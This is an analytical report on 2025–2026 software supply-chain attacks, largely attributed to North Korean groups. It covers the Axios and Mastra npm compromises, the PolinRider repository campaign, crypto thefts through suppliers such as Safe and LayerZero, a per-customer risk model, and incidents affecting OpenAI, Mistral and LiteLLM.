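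| 31 March, 00:05 | A scanner run by Socket, a security company, flags it as malware |
| 00:21 | The attackers release Axios 1.14.1 |
| 00:23 | Huntress records its first infection, on a Mac |
| About 01:00 | The attackers release Axios 0.30.4, and outsiders start reporting the compromise |
| 01:38 | A second maintainer proposes a warning on the malicious versions and contacts npm |
| 03:15 | npm removes both versions of Axios |
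| 03:29 | npm removes plain-crypto-js |

Socket flagged plain-crypto-js 16 minutes before the first malicious Axios release. The package was then new and obscure, with no visible connection to Axios, and it stayed on npm for more than three hours. An automatic warning could have prevented the attack only if npm or the companies installing packages had acted on it immediately.

People outside the project noticed the malicious release within about 40 minutes and posted warnings on Axios's GitHub page. The attackers also controlled Saayman's GitHub account and used it to delete the warnings. According to Datadog Security Labs, the second maintainer, known as DigitalBrainJS, had fewer rights than that account. DigitalBrainJS could not remove the attackers from the project or stop them from undoing any repair. Only npm could end the attack, and doing so took another hour and a half.

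After installing the backdoor, the malware deleted its own script and replaced the package's description with a clean copy, so anyone who opened the folder later would have seen what looked like an ordinary encryption library. Huntress therefore advised companies to treat the folder's presence alone as evidence of an infection.

### What is known about the victims

Huntress counted at least 135 computers that contacted the attackers' server. Sophos' *axios npm package compromised to deploy malware* reports infections among Sophos customers from about 00:45, with widespread effects 15 minutes later. eSentire's *Examining the blast radius from the axios npm supply chain compromise* identifies 19 affected customers, most of them in the software industry. Each company can count only its own customers, so the total could be far higher.

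These figures count infections, not thefts. The backdoor first sent the attackers details of the computer, its running programs and the contents of some folders, then checked for instructions every 60 seconds. An operator could have used it to copy passwords or install more malware, but Sophos had seen no such activity when it published its findings. Huntress also found that by 02:25 the attackers' server was responding only intermittently, so some later installations may never have received the backdoor.

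Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) warned in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* that hundreds of thousands of stolen secrets could be circulating. That figure covers both the Axios compromise and a series of attacks that month by TeamPCP, a group that Google does not link to North Korea and whose malware was built to steal credentials. Google said the secrets could enable further supply-chain compromises, extortion and cryptocurrency theft.

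There are no known reports of cryptocurrency theft through Axios. Infected computers commonly held cloud credentials and publishing tokens, so Huntress told victims to rebuild the computers and replace every secret stored on them. A company that missed the infection would not have known to take these steps.

### Amazon's case for a single group

In July 2026, Amazon linked the Axios compromise to two earlier operations. It said the same North Korean group had planted malware in typo-crypto, a little-used package, in March 2025 and compromised two very popular packages, debug and chalk, that September. MeriTalk's *Amazon links North Korea to open source software attacks* dates the announcement to 29 July.

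The September attack began with a phishing email to Josh Junon, a developer known as "qix". Huntress reports that it led to the compromise of 18 popular packages, and that the added code targeted cryptocurrency transactions on several blockchains. Like the altered page at Safe, this code was aimed at payments, whereas the Axios malware gave its operators general control of a computer. AWS cites an estimate by Wiz, a cloud security company, that the malicious packages affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours. The estimate does not cover financial losses.

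Before July, according to AWS, nobody had publicly connected any of the 2025 cases with this group. Huntress's article from that April names UNC1069 as Google's suspect for Axios but gives no culprit for debug and chalk. The typo-crypto malware seems to have gone unreported until Amazon found it and submitted it to a public database in 2026, so there was apparently nothing to attribute before then.

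While examining domain records connected with the Axios attack, Amazon's researchers found a domain registered in 2025 that led them to an older package, typo-crypto. Its malicious file imitated a well-known library and became active only when it received a particular input. Few people had downloaded the package. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, called the campaign "a rehearsal", according to CyberScoop.

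AWS makes the wider attribution with medium confidence, based on similar control servers and methods, including reused code, tampered packages and scripts that run on installation.

The published evidence supports some links between the attacks better than others. The domain is a specific link between Axios and typo-crypto, although AWS does not explain who controlled it at each point. Tampered packages and installation scripts are much weaker evidence because many unrelated attackers use them, and AWS says the typo-crypto file waited for its trigger rather than running on installation. Reused code could be a strong link for debug and chalk, but AWS does not show which code the attacks shared, and its published technical details cover only typo-crypto.

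On 11 August AWS also corrected its account of how the attackers got in, saying they had deceived a maintainer in the debug, chalk and Axios cases but not in the typo-crypto case. Those three cases are only loosely alike, since Junon received a phishing email, while people posing as a real company deceived Saayman over two weeks.

Google and Microsoft both attributed the Axios compromise to North Korea, and Sophos separately found traces of a North Korean group it calls NICKEL GLADSTONE, so the attribution does not depend on Amazon's work. Amazon's assessment of the debug and chalk compromises is plausible, but outsiders cannot yet check it.

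### The Mastra packages

On 17 June 2026, attackers used the same approach against Mastra, a free framework for building AI applications and agents. They took over an npm account with publishing rights across the whole project and added a malicious dependency to more than 140 packages. Cybersecurity Help's *Over 140 Mastra npm packages compromised in supply chain attack* reports that the account belonged to a former contributor. If so, Mastra had left publishing rights with someone who no longer needed them, much as Axios had kept a token it had meant to replace.

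Wiz's *Mastra packages trojanized with malicious dependency* reports 116 affected packages in 27 minutes, while Cybersecurity Help reports 144 malicious versions in 88 minutes. Wiz may have counted only the first part of the same burst. Wiz also puts total downloads across all of Mastra's packages at more than 28 million a month.

Microsoft (2026) describes an attack that closely followed the Axios pattern. The attackers created easy-day-js, an imitation of a popular date-handling package, and first published a harmless version. About 18 hours later they published a malicious one, and 19 minutes after that they began releasing Mastra packages that depended on easy-day-js. These packages were set to accept the harmless version or any newer one in the same series, so npm supplied the malicious version.

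Microsoft noticed the attack because of how the new release reached npm. An automated build had published every previous version of the main Mastra package. Someone published this one by hand, from an account with an anonymous email address, and the project's source code showed no matching change. The malicious Axios release was also published by hand without a matching change in the source code.

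Two days later, Microsoft attributed the attack with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, its name for CryptoCore. In both the Axios and Mastra attacks, the Windows malware hid a file under the same name, disguised its startup entry as a Microsoft update and posed as the obsolete browser Internet Explorer 8. Someone else could have copied these features, because Huntress had published the Axios malware's Windows code in full. Microsoft's better evidence is that it had already seen the servers and the later backdoor in other Sapphire Sleet campaigns.

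The Mastra malware checked Chrome, Edge and Brave for 166 wallet extensions, which are browser add-ons that let people hold and spend cryptocurrency. It also copied the browser history and listed the computer's installed and running programs. Microsoft saw the operators take over high-value targets by hand. They installed a second backdoor, told Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore a system folder, and gave themselves the highest level of access to the machine.

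Developers use Mastra to build AI applications, so their computers are likely to hold keys for paid AI services. Microsoft's list of what the malware collected automatically does not include these keys, but the operators could have taken them once they controlled a computer. Microsoft advised victims to replace any credentials, tokens or API keys stored on affected systems. The evidence that these keys were exposed is stronger than the evidence that the attackers targeted them.

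### PolinRider and the problem of counting repositories

The Axios and Mastra attackers each took over one well-placed account. In PolinRider, another North Korean campaign, the attackers infect many individual developers and spread malware through whatever those developers can edit.

Many infections begin with a fake job. A recruiter sends a programming test, which infects the candidate's computer when the candidate installs its packages or opens its folder in a code editor. According to The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026), the attackers then steal the developer's GitHub tokens and add malicious code to repositories (projects' files and their change histories) that the developer can access.

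The attackers also try to make the additions look old. OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider DPRK Attack Expands Across GitHub* (2026) describes a script that rewrites the latest recorded change while keeping its original date, then forces the altered history onto GitHub. A colleague looking through the recent changes would see nothing new. The malware fetches its next stage from transactions on public blockchains, which investigators cannot delete, although they can get an ordinary web server shut down.

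PolinRider's reported size has grown quickly, though the figures do not all count the same thing.

| Date in 2026 | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | 675 | Infected repositories | OpenSourceMalware |
| 11 April | 1,951 | Infected repositories | OpenSourceMalware |
| July | 108 | Malicious packages and browser extensions | ThaiCERT |
| November | More than 7,600 | Infected repositories | The Hacker News |
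| November | 375 | Repositories with one new Python version of the malware | SafeDep, in The Hacker News |

PolinRider's July and November figures count different things, so the seventyfold difference between them does not measure the campaign's growth. ThaiCERT's *PolinRider Campaign Found Distributing 108 Malicious Packages and Browser Extensions* (2026) reports the July figure, which covers items that the attackers distributed through npm, Chrome and two other software stores. A package in a store can reach everyone who installs or updates it, whereas code in a repository affects only people who copy and run the project, unless someone publishes it as a package. SafeDep, a software security company, found no evidence that anyone had distributed the Python version through npm or PyPI.

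Some of the spring increase came from better searching. OpenSourceMalware's earlier method had missed many repositories because GitHub limits each search to 1,000 results and leaves out copies of other people's projects by default. The infections appear genuine, since the researchers checked 36 of the newly found repositories at random and all contained PolinRider's code.

Many of these repositories probably put nobody else at risk. OpenSourceMalware traced 34 of them to one fake employer, a shoe shop called ShoeVista. The victims were job candidates who had completed its programming test and uploaded their answers to GitHub, where apparently nobody had copied or bookmarked them. OpenSourceMalware acknowledges that these cases are not supply-chain compromises in the traditional sense.

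Other cases had more potential to spread. Trend Micro, which examined what appears to be the same activity in March, found signs of infection in repositories belonging to DataStax, a database company, and Neutralinojs, a toolkit for building desktop programs. One such repository could matter more than hundreds of abandoned job tests, so the number of infected repositories is a poor measure of the danger.

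The campaign's start date is also uncertain. SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Target Open Source Developers in Supply Chain Attacks* dates the campaign to December 2025, but The Hacker News has since reported evidence of activity as early as February 2025.

### Broad collection and narrow targeting

The attackers at JumpCloud and Safe chose their victims in advance. Attackers who publish an npm package normally cannot do this, because npm offers the same file to everyone. They have to sort through their victims after infecting them, as the attackers at 3CX did. The Mastra malware searched for wallet extensions, which gave its operators a quick way to find the people worth pursuing.

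Attacks that reach all of a package's users are also discovered sooner. Outsiders reported the Axios compromise within 40 minutes, whereas the altered file on Safe's website went unnoticed for almost two days and JumpCloud took eight days to find the malicious commands. But package attackers can succeed in less time, because infections begin within minutes and removing a package from npm doesn't clean the computers that have already run it.

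Attacks on ordinary developers immediately bring in little money compared with the Bybit theft. The Record's *North Korean hackers siphon more than $12 million from crypto users* describes an investigation by the security company Expel into a group that targets web developers. In the first three months of 2026, the group took up to $12 million from wallets on 2,726 infected computers, or at most about $4,400 per computer. Its malware included two programs that OpenSourceMalware also found in PolinRider. However, Expel's figure covers attacks on personal devices in general, and it is unclear how much of the money, if any, came through tampered repositories.

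A developer's credentials can be worth far more to attackers than the developer's wallet. Blake (2026), in *North Korean Hackers Target Open-Source Devs With Hidden Malware*, quotes Socket's warning that PolinRider's victims could lose credentials for package registries, source code, cloud accounts and automated builds. Attackers could use any of these to get into an employer's systems, and could use a registry credential to tamper with another package. Unit 42, quoted by The Hacker News, argues that North Korean groups use package registries mainly to get into companies, whereas ordinary criminals release self-spreading malware to steal whatever they find.

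The difference between broad and narrow attacks may have more to do with who carries them out than with any change in North Korean strategy. Investigators attribute the JumpCloud and Safe intrusions to TraderTraitor, and Axios and Mastra to CryptoCore. PolinRider belongs with a long-running series of fake job interviews that researchers attribute to a third group, Famous Chollima. AppleJeus had already used the broad method at 3CX in 2023.

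Stolen credentials also make the eventual damage hard to trace. An attacker who logs in with a developer's token looks much like the developer, and if the login comes months after the company installed the malicious package, it may have no reason to connect the two. OpenSourceMalware found a repository that contained both an older and a newer version of PolinRider's code, which suggests that the attackers return to developers they have already infected.

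## How often these routes reached the assets

The Axios compromise put malware on at least 135 computers and led to no known theft. The altered page at Safe acted on one customer's wallet and cost that customer about $1.5 billion. In each of the four main cases, the attackers had a way into a great many organisations. Across all four, as far as anyone has reported, they followed up at only a handful and stole from one.

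| | 3CX | JumpCloud | Safe | Axios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted position | Build environment for a signed desktop app | Commands sent to customers' devices | Website where customers approve transfers | Publishing rights for an npm package |
| Time from entry to discovery | Nearly a year, if the attackers entered in April 2022 | 3 days to the first alert, 15 to the malicious commands | 17 days | Unknown for the maintainer's computer, about 40 minutes for the malicious release |
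| Organisations exposed | Unknown share of more than 600,000 customers | More than 200,000 customers | Unknown number that opened the site over 47 hours | Unknown, on at least 135 computers |
| Organisations pursued | Unknown, but fewer than 10 machines had the Gopuram backdoor | Fewer than 5 | 1 | None reported |
| Known theft | None | None | $1.5 billion | None |
| Who detected it | Customers' security software, then outside security companies | JumpCloud's staff | Bybit, after the theft | Socket's scanner, then package users |

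If each machine with the Gopuram backdoor belonged to a different 3CX customer, the attackers pursued fewer than one customer in 60,000. The rate at JumpCloud was similar. But the 3CX figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Kaspersky could count only the machines it could see, and MITRE says that 3CX has 12 million users but that the attack affected only some systems. Kaspersky's research site, Securelist, reported most infections in Brazil, Germany, Italy and France. That probably reflects where Kaspersky's and 3CX's products were popular, since the attackers chose their targets after the initial infection.

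### The two thefts of April 2026

North Korean hackers carried out two very large thefts in April 2026, and only one of them ran through a supplier.

On 18 April, TraderTraitor took about $292 million from KelpDAO, which issues a token called rsETH. KelpDAO ran a bridge for moving the token between blockchains, using LayerZero's messaging system. Before the bridge released tokens on Ethereum, a verifier had to confirm that a matching transaction had taken place on the other blockchain. KelpDAO relied on a single verifier, which LayerZero operated.

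LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) describes an intrusion much like the one at Safe. On 6 March the attackers persuaded a LayerZero developer to copy a malicious GitHub project, which installed two backdoors on the developer's Mac laptop. They collected session keys from the laptop and, from 30 March, used them to enter LayerZero's cloud account through commercial VPNs. There they altered the working memory of servers that supplied the verifier with data about other blockchains. The servers then sent false data to the verifier but correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools.

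The verifier also checked outside providers, so the attackers flooded those with traffic until it fell back on the two altered servers. About an hour later, they used its signed confirmation of a transaction that had never happened to unlock the tokens. They had been inside LayerZero for 43 days. LayerZero found no evidence that they had compromised anything beyond this group of servers, so they apparently never had the verifier's signing keys. As at Bybit, they got something false signed with genuine keys.

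LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, called the theft a direct consequence of KelpDAO's decision to use one verifier. KelpDAO replied that LayerZero had approved the arrangement (Miller, 2026, *KelpDAO and LayerZero Dispute Over $292 Million Exploit*). LayerZero's later report adds that KelpDAO had switched from two verifiers to one. These accounts can all be true, but the theft still belongs among the supplier cases because the attackers forged the evidence inside LayerZero's systems. LayerZero now refuses to act as anyone's sole verifier.

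Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million on 1 April. No published account traces that theft to a compromised supplier. People working for the attackers met Drift's contributors in person over several months, and CertiK's *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* (2026) says they deposited millions of dollars to build trust.

TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) reports that in late March the attackers induced members of Drift's Security Council, who jointly controlled important settings, to sign transactions that looked routine. A signed Solana transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds, but a feature called a durable nonce keeps it valid indefinitely. On 27 March, the council's rules changed to require only two of five approvals, with no waiting period. TRM Labs attributes the change to Drift, whereas CertiK says the attackers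 made it. On 1 April, the attackers submitted the held transactions and emptied the exchange in about 12 minutes by borrowing real assets against a nearly worthless token they had created.

ForkLog lists three ways the attackers may have got into Drift's computers: a code repository, a fake wallet app, and code that ran when someone opened a file in an editor. The last may have exploited a weakness in a trusted program, which is different from taking over the company that makes it. On current evidence, the attackers deceived Drift directly.

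It is also unclear which group robbed Drift. The exchange first attributed the theft with medium confidence to UNC4736, the group behind the 3CX intrusion (The Hacker News, 2026). SOLANA·HUB's *Drift posts recovery update* reports that Mandiant later attributed it to UNC6862. It is therefore too early to conclude that the 3CX attackers had stopped attacking through suppliers and begun deceiving their targets directly.

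### Suppliers' share of North Korean thefts

Supply-chain compromises account for very few North Korean thefts but most of the money stolen. CertiK counted 79 North Korean thefts in 2025 and seven in the first four months of 2026. CertiK (2025) recorded 630 incidents by all attackers in 2025. Only two were supply-chain incidents, but together they caused larger losses than any other type of attack. One was presumably the Bybit theft, and the other may or may not have been North Korean.

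| Period | All North Korean thefts | Through a supplier | Share by count | Share by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 79, worth $2.06 billion | 1 or 2, worth at least $1.5 billion | 1–3% | At least 73% |
| January to April 2026 | 7, worth $621 million | At least 1, worth $291 million | At least 14% | At least 47% |

The 2026 shares are minimums because CertiK does not explain how the attackers carried out the five smaller thefts, which together came to about $45 million. Some of the remaining thefts did not involve directly deceiving a key holder, though CertiK says North Korean groups usually first get in through fake investors, job interviews and malicious code repositories.

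The Bybit theft dominates the 2025 figures. Without it, North Korean groups made 78 thefts totaling about $560 million, an average of roughly $7 million, and the supplier share would depend entirely on the other supply-chain incident CertiK counted. North Korea's share of all cryptocurrency stolen that year would fall from about 60% to 29%. TRM Labs put the share at 39% in 2024, so without Bybit, 2025 might have looked like a decline, although the two companies count differently.

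CrowdStrike also estimates that Bybit accounted for most of North Korean groups' thefts in 2025, at $1.46 billion of $2.02 billion, or 72% (Fortune, 2026). *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025) cites Chainalysis's figure of 59% for North Korea's share of all stolen cryptocurrency. Chainalysis's 76% figure, reported by The Record, covers only thefts from cryptocurrency services. The 76% in TRM Labs' title is a separate figure for North Korea's share of hacking losses from January to April 2026.

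For those four months, CertiK puts North Korea's share at only 55%. It counted 185 incidents and about $1.1 billion in losses, while TRM Labs' percentages imply fewer than 80 incidents and about $760 million. The companies disagree mostly about thefts by other attackers, and they give nearly the same losses for KelpDAO and Drift. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* found that the first half of the year had more hacks than any earlier six-month period. Most were exploits of flawed smart contracts and brought in little money.

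The share by value is similar over a longer period. The thefts from Bybit and DMM Bitcoin, both carried out through suppliers, make up about 65% of the $2.8 billion that MSMT counted as stolen from January 2024 to September 2025. If WazirX also lost its money through a supplier, which is disputed, the share rises to about 73%.

The shares also depend on what an analyst means by a supply-chain attack. CertiK calls such attacks North Korea's signature and, in the same report, calls social engineering (deceiving people into giving access) its dominant method. The Bybit and KelpDAO thefts fit both descriptions, since each began when attackers deceived a supplier's developer. An analyst who classified thefts by their first step would group both with Drift. It is more useful for a key holder to know whose employee the attackers deceived, because a company can train and monitor only its own employees.

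### Whether the victims were well defended

The public evidence does not establish that North Korean groups go through suppliers because the key holders are too well defended. Nobody has published the names of the companies pursued through 3CX and JumpCloud, so their defences are unknown. Among the other organisations, each one with strong controls also had at least one clear security failure.

| Organisation | Strong controls | Plain failures |
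|---|---|---|
| 3CX | Signed releases, VPN for remote access | Administrator rights on a login stolen from a personal computer, a week of alerts without action |
| JumpCloud | Alert within three days, prompt removal of the engineer's access | Long-lived credentials, developer access that led to customers' devices |
| Safe | Repeated multifactor authentication, code review, few privileged staff | One laptop could change the live website, no effective check on live files |
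| Bybit | Cold wallet, hardware signing devices, three signers | Blind signing, one web page for all three signers |
| Axios | Two-factor authentication, partial use of trusted publishing | Old publishing token still active |
| LayerZero | Mandatory multifactor authentication, malware monitoring, outside data providers | Verifier kept signing when only its own servers were answering |
| KelpDAO | Two verifiers, until it changed the setting | One verifier at the time of the theft |

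The Bybit theft is good evidence that attackers can get around strong key protection by going through a supplier, but Bybit had not protected its transaction approvals well.

KelpDAO is weaker evidence because its bridge needed only one verifier's approval to release nearly $300 million. A second verifier would have stopped the theft, provided it did not get its information from the same servers. LayerZero had more of the standard protections than KelpDAO, its customer. It used multifactor authentication, but the attackers got around this with session keys taken after login, and the malware detection software on the developer's laptop missed both backdoors.

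Drift also required several people to approve important changes, yet attackers who targeted it directly took almost as much as TraderTraitor took from KelpDAO through LayerZero 17 days later. Requiring multiple approvals therefore did not make direct deception impractical there. North Korean groups seem to use whichever route is available, and compromising a supplier helps more against some defences than others.

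A supplier's place in the approval process seems to matter more than how well defended its customers are. Ginco, Safe and LayerZero handled transactions or the evidence for them, so attackers who controlled their systems could get a false transaction approved. At 3CX, JumpCloud and Axios, the attackers gained access to ordinary computers and still had to find a key, or someone who could approve a payment, before losing that access. None of those three intrusions led to a known theft.

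### What unreported cases would change

The known cases are not enough to establish how often supplier compromises end in theft. One of the four main cases did, or three of six if Ginco and LayerZero are included. The true rate is probably lower than one in two, because compromises that end in theft are more likely to be discovered. A theft of hundreds of millions of dollars draws investigators, who trace it back to the supplier. Without a theft, outsiders learn of a compromise only if someone notices the malware and the supplier admits to it, so attackers who looked through a supplier's customers and left might never be counted.

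Some thefts through suppliers may have been attributed to other causes. CertiK says that in at least five major exchange thefts, investigators initially suspected an insider because the attackers knew so much about the company. TraderTraitor sometimes waits more than six months between entry and theft, and by then the logs needed to trace the entry to a supplier may be gone. A small firm may also never pay for the investigation that would uncover the supplier's role.

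A few thefts could therefore change the share by count considerably. If six more of the 79 thefts in 2025 had begun at a supplier, the share would rise from at most 3% to between 9% and 10%. Including unreported thefts could lower it. CertiK says that mainstream reporting omits hundreds of smaller thefts from individuals, founders and small projects, and most of these probably involved deceiving the victim directly.

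Uncounted thefts would have less effect on the supplier share by value. If North Korean groups stole another $560 million in 2025 that nobody counted, doubling everything they took apart from Bybit, and none of it came through suppliers, the supplier share would still be about 57%. CertiK also claims that smaller thefts collectively rival the largest ones, but in its own figures for 2025, the other 78 thefts together came to little more than a third of the amount stolen from Bybit.

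Most accounts probably undercount the customers pursued, because investigators could see only some of the victims. JumpCloud's own count is better because the attackers had to leave a record in its database for each device they targeted. Even if the true number were ten times higher, it would still be a tiny fraction of the customers exposed.

### Estimating one customer's risk

A company wants to know its own chance of losing assets through a supplier, which depends on three probabilities for each one. Let *v* be the chance that attackers compromise the supplier in a given year, *s* the chance that they then select this customer, and *r* the chance that their access gets them to the asset. All three must happen, so the chance of a loss through that supplier is *v* × *s* × *r*, and the chance of avoiding one is 1 − *vsr*. If the suppliers are independent, multiplying the chances of avoiding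 a loss gives the chance of getting through the year without any. The company's yearly risk is therefore

*P* = 1 − ∏(1 − *vsr*)

where ∏ means multiplying together the terms for all the suppliers, each with its own *v*, *s* and *r*.

Suppose a hypothetical company has 50 suppliers, each with *v* = 2% and *r* = 50%. If attackers who control a supplier have a 5% chance of selecting this company, each supplier adds a risk of 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0005. The total is 1 − 0.9995⁵⁰, or about 2.5% a year. If they are certain to select it, the risk from each supplier is 0.01 and the total is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

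The real selection rates look much more reassuring. At JumpCloud, the attackers selected at most 0.002% of customers, which in the same example gives a risk of about one in 100,000 a year. Blockport's *LayerZero apologizes after RPC breach led to $300M KelpDAO hack* reports that the theft affected 0.14% of the applications using LayerZero, which gives a risk of about one in 1,400 a year.

These averages greatly understate the risk to a company with a lot to steal, because attackers do not choose customers at random. At Safe, the selection rate averaged over all customers was tiny, but it was 100% for Bybit and zero for nearly everyone else. A large exchange should assume that attackers who get into one of its suppliers will look for it specifically, and set *s* close to 100%. A small design studio using the same supplier can reasonably set *s* near zero, at least for cryptocurrency theft.

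A valuable customer can also raise *v*. The Bybit thieves may have broken into Safe because Bybit used it. Serving a large exchange makes a supplier worth months of work to attackers who would ignore it if it served only small firms. Historical rates of compromise across all suppliers would then understate the danger to that exchange.

Using an average *r* is also unsafe because *r* varies so much between suppliers. Suppose a sought-after company has one wallet provider with *r* = 90% and 49 office suppliers with *r* = 2%, each with *v* = 2%. The wallet provider alone adds a risk of 1.8% a year, and the other 49 together add about 1.9%. A security team that divided its attention equally among the 50 suppliers would give 2% of it to the wallet provider, which accounts for nearly half the risk.

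The formula's other weakness is that it assumes suppliers are independent. Many of them use the same cloud companies and free packages, so a compromise like the one at Axios could reach several in one night. Suppose all 50 suppliers could be compromised only through one shared package, which had a 2% chance of being compromised each year. For a customer that attackers were certain to select, the yearly risk would fall from 39% to about 2%, because in most years no supplier would be compromised. But in a year when the package was compromised, attackers would have 50 ways in at once, and a loss would be almost certain.

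A shared package usually adds a risk on top of suppliers' own weaknesses. If the 2% for each supplier covers only its own weaknesses, the package is a fifty-first route, and it may not appear on the company's list of suppliers. Trading Technologies, for example, was not on any such list at 3CX.

Shared suppliers also make it more likely that many companies will lose money at the same time. Bybit covered part of its loss by borrowing from a competitor. If the code on Safe's website had emptied every large wallet that used the site, far fewer competitors might have been able to lend.

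## Supply-chain intrusions that have reached AI developers

OpenAI was one of the companies that ran the malicious release of the Axios software package on 31 March 2026. An automated job that signs OpenAI's Mac apps installed the package while the job had access to the company's signing certificate. OpenAI thinks the malware probably did not copy the certificate. Google and Microsoft attribute the Axios compromise to North Korean hackers.

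Other supply-chain attacks on AI developers in 2026 did more confirmed damage, but the available evidence does not link them to North Korea. Researchers attribute several of them to TeamPCP, a criminal group that emerged in late 2025, and the attacker behind another is unidentified.

### The certificate in OpenAI's signing job

According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the job ran on GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated tasks on a project's code. The job had access to the certificate and to the material OpenAI uses for notarisation, a separate step in which Apple scans an app for malware before macOS will open it normally. OpenAI used both for ChatGPT Desktop, the Atlas browser and two versions of Codex, its programming assistant.

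OpenAI based its conclusion about the certificate on when the malware ran, when the job received the certificate and the order of the job's steps. It also cited "other mitigating factors" without listing them. The malware presumably first ran before the certificate arrived. That alone would not rule out theft, because the Axios backdoor checked for new instructions every 60 seconds, and OpenAI did not say whether the backdoor was still running when the certificate arrived. But the attackers had many other infected computers to deal with. To take the certificate, they would have had to notice this job before it finished or prepare a command that searched for certificates automatically.

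A thief with the certificate could have signed a malicious program so that it appeared to come from OpenAI. With the notarisation material as well, the thief could have submitted the program to Apple for approval. The thief would still have needed a way to get people to install it, since neither item gave control of OpenAI's website or update system. The 3CX attackers were in a much stronger position because 3CX itself delivered their code to its customers.

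OpenAI treated the certificate as stolen anyway. It replaced the certificate, released new versions of its Mac apps and worked with Apple to stop anyone from notarising new software with the old one. It scheduled full revocation for 8 May, four weeks after announcing the incident, because revoking the certificate at once could have stopped people from installing genuine OpenAI apps or opening them for the first time. In the meantime, macOS would have blocked a newly made fake unless the user overrode the warning. Trading Technologies, by contrast, had never revoked the certificate that attackers misused to sign X_TRADER.

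OpenAI traced the problem to two settings. The job identified a component by a floating tag, which its publisher can move to a newer version, instead of by a commit hash, which always refers to the same code. It also had no minimum release age, which would have made the package installer ignore very new releases. Even a one-day minimum would have excluded the malicious Axios, which npm removed after about three hours.

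OpenAI does not name the attackers in its account. Outside experts attributed the takeover of Axios to North Korea, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the group was targeting OpenAI in particular.

OpenAI did not name the outside forensics firm it hired, so the public has only OpenAI's word that the certificate was probably safe. OpenAI's review of past notarisations is better evidence on whether anyone misused the certificate. The company could account for every program notarised with the old material, and a malicious program notarised in its name should have stood out.

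### A second intrusion at OpenAI

Six weeks later, OpenAI had to replace its certificates again. On 11 May, attackers exploited weaknesses in the package publishing process of TanStack, a free set of tools for building web applications. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* attributes the attack to TeamPCP and reports 84 malicious files across 42 packages. The attack was part of the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign, which affected more than 170 packages that day.

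The malware reached two OpenAI employees' computers, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). It used their access to get into some of the company's internal code repositories and copied what OpenAI called "limited credential material". OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had taken anything else from the repositories or used the credentials. It isolated the computers, ended the employees' sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted code releases.

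The repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's iOS, macOS and Windows apps. In its answers to users' questions, OpenAI also listed Android. It did not say whether the certificates were among the credentials the malware copied. OpenAI replaced all the certificates and gave Mac users until 12 June to update.

The May exposure was in one respect worse than the Axios incident. In the Axios incident, the signing job received its certificate at a particular point in its run, so the malware had only a short time to take it. In May, the certificates were stored in repositories that employees could reach from their own computers, so malware on one of those computers could search for them at any time.

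After the Axios incident, OpenAI began phasing in a minimum release age for packages and software that checks where new packages come from. The two employees' computers had not yet received the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. OpenAI disclosed this attack two days after it happened, compared with ten days for the Axios incident.

Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models, was exposed through its own product. Attackers in the same campaign uploaded to PyPI a malicious version of mistralai, the package that Python programs use to call Mistral's models. LiteLLM (2026) credits the security company Aikido with the discovery and explains that the malware ran whenever a program loaded the package. LiteLLM's software also connects to Mistral's models, but it was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly, without the package.

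The malicious release put Mistral's customers at risk. It is evidence that the attackers found a way to publish under the package's name, which they could have done without entering the systems where Mistral trains or stores its models. TeamPCP also claims to have Mistral's source code, but this is unverified.

### How a security scanner exposed LiteLLM's users

LiteLLM is a free gateway that lets a company send requests to many developers' AI models through one program. It is a tempting target because it may hold the company's keys for all those models. Attackers published malicious versions of it in March and October 2026.

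The March attack began with a compromise of Trivy, a free program that checks software for known weaknesses. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a tampered version of Trivy on 19 March. LiteLLM's automated build installed Trivy to scan its code, and the tampered scanner could read the secrets stored in the same environment, including the tokens for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI.

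On 24 March, TeamPCP used those tokens to bypass LiteLLM's build process and publish two malicious versions. They were on PyPI for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and SSH keys, which give access to other computers. SOCRadar reports that the malware also looked specifically for keys to OpenAI's and Anthropic's services. Several popular AI tools, including MLflow and CrewAI, depend on LiteLLM, so their users could also have received a malicious version.

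People who used LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because the image pins every package to an exact version. LiteLLM later moved its security scans out of the environment that publishes releases, as its *Security Townhall Updates* had proposed, so a tampered scanner should no longer be able to read the publishing tokens.

The attack passed through an AI company but was probably not aimed at one. Trend Micro concluded that TeamPCP's campaign reached LiteLLM through tools that developers share, and that it did not specifically target AI infrastructure.

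### What the stolen archive contains

In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack. The archive contained 433,909 files. Hudson Rock linked 118,829 records from automated build machines to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's AWS, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which all develop AI models. Screenshots showed AWS keys, Salesforce secrets and keys to AI services.

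A second company, CloudSEK, put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500. CloudSEK and Hudson Rock were probably studying copies of the same archive, since each had about 434,000 files, although Help Net Security describes CloudSEK's data as a separate set. If so, their agreement does little to confirm the total. Better support for the data comes from Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, who said he had confirmed with several victims that it was genuine.

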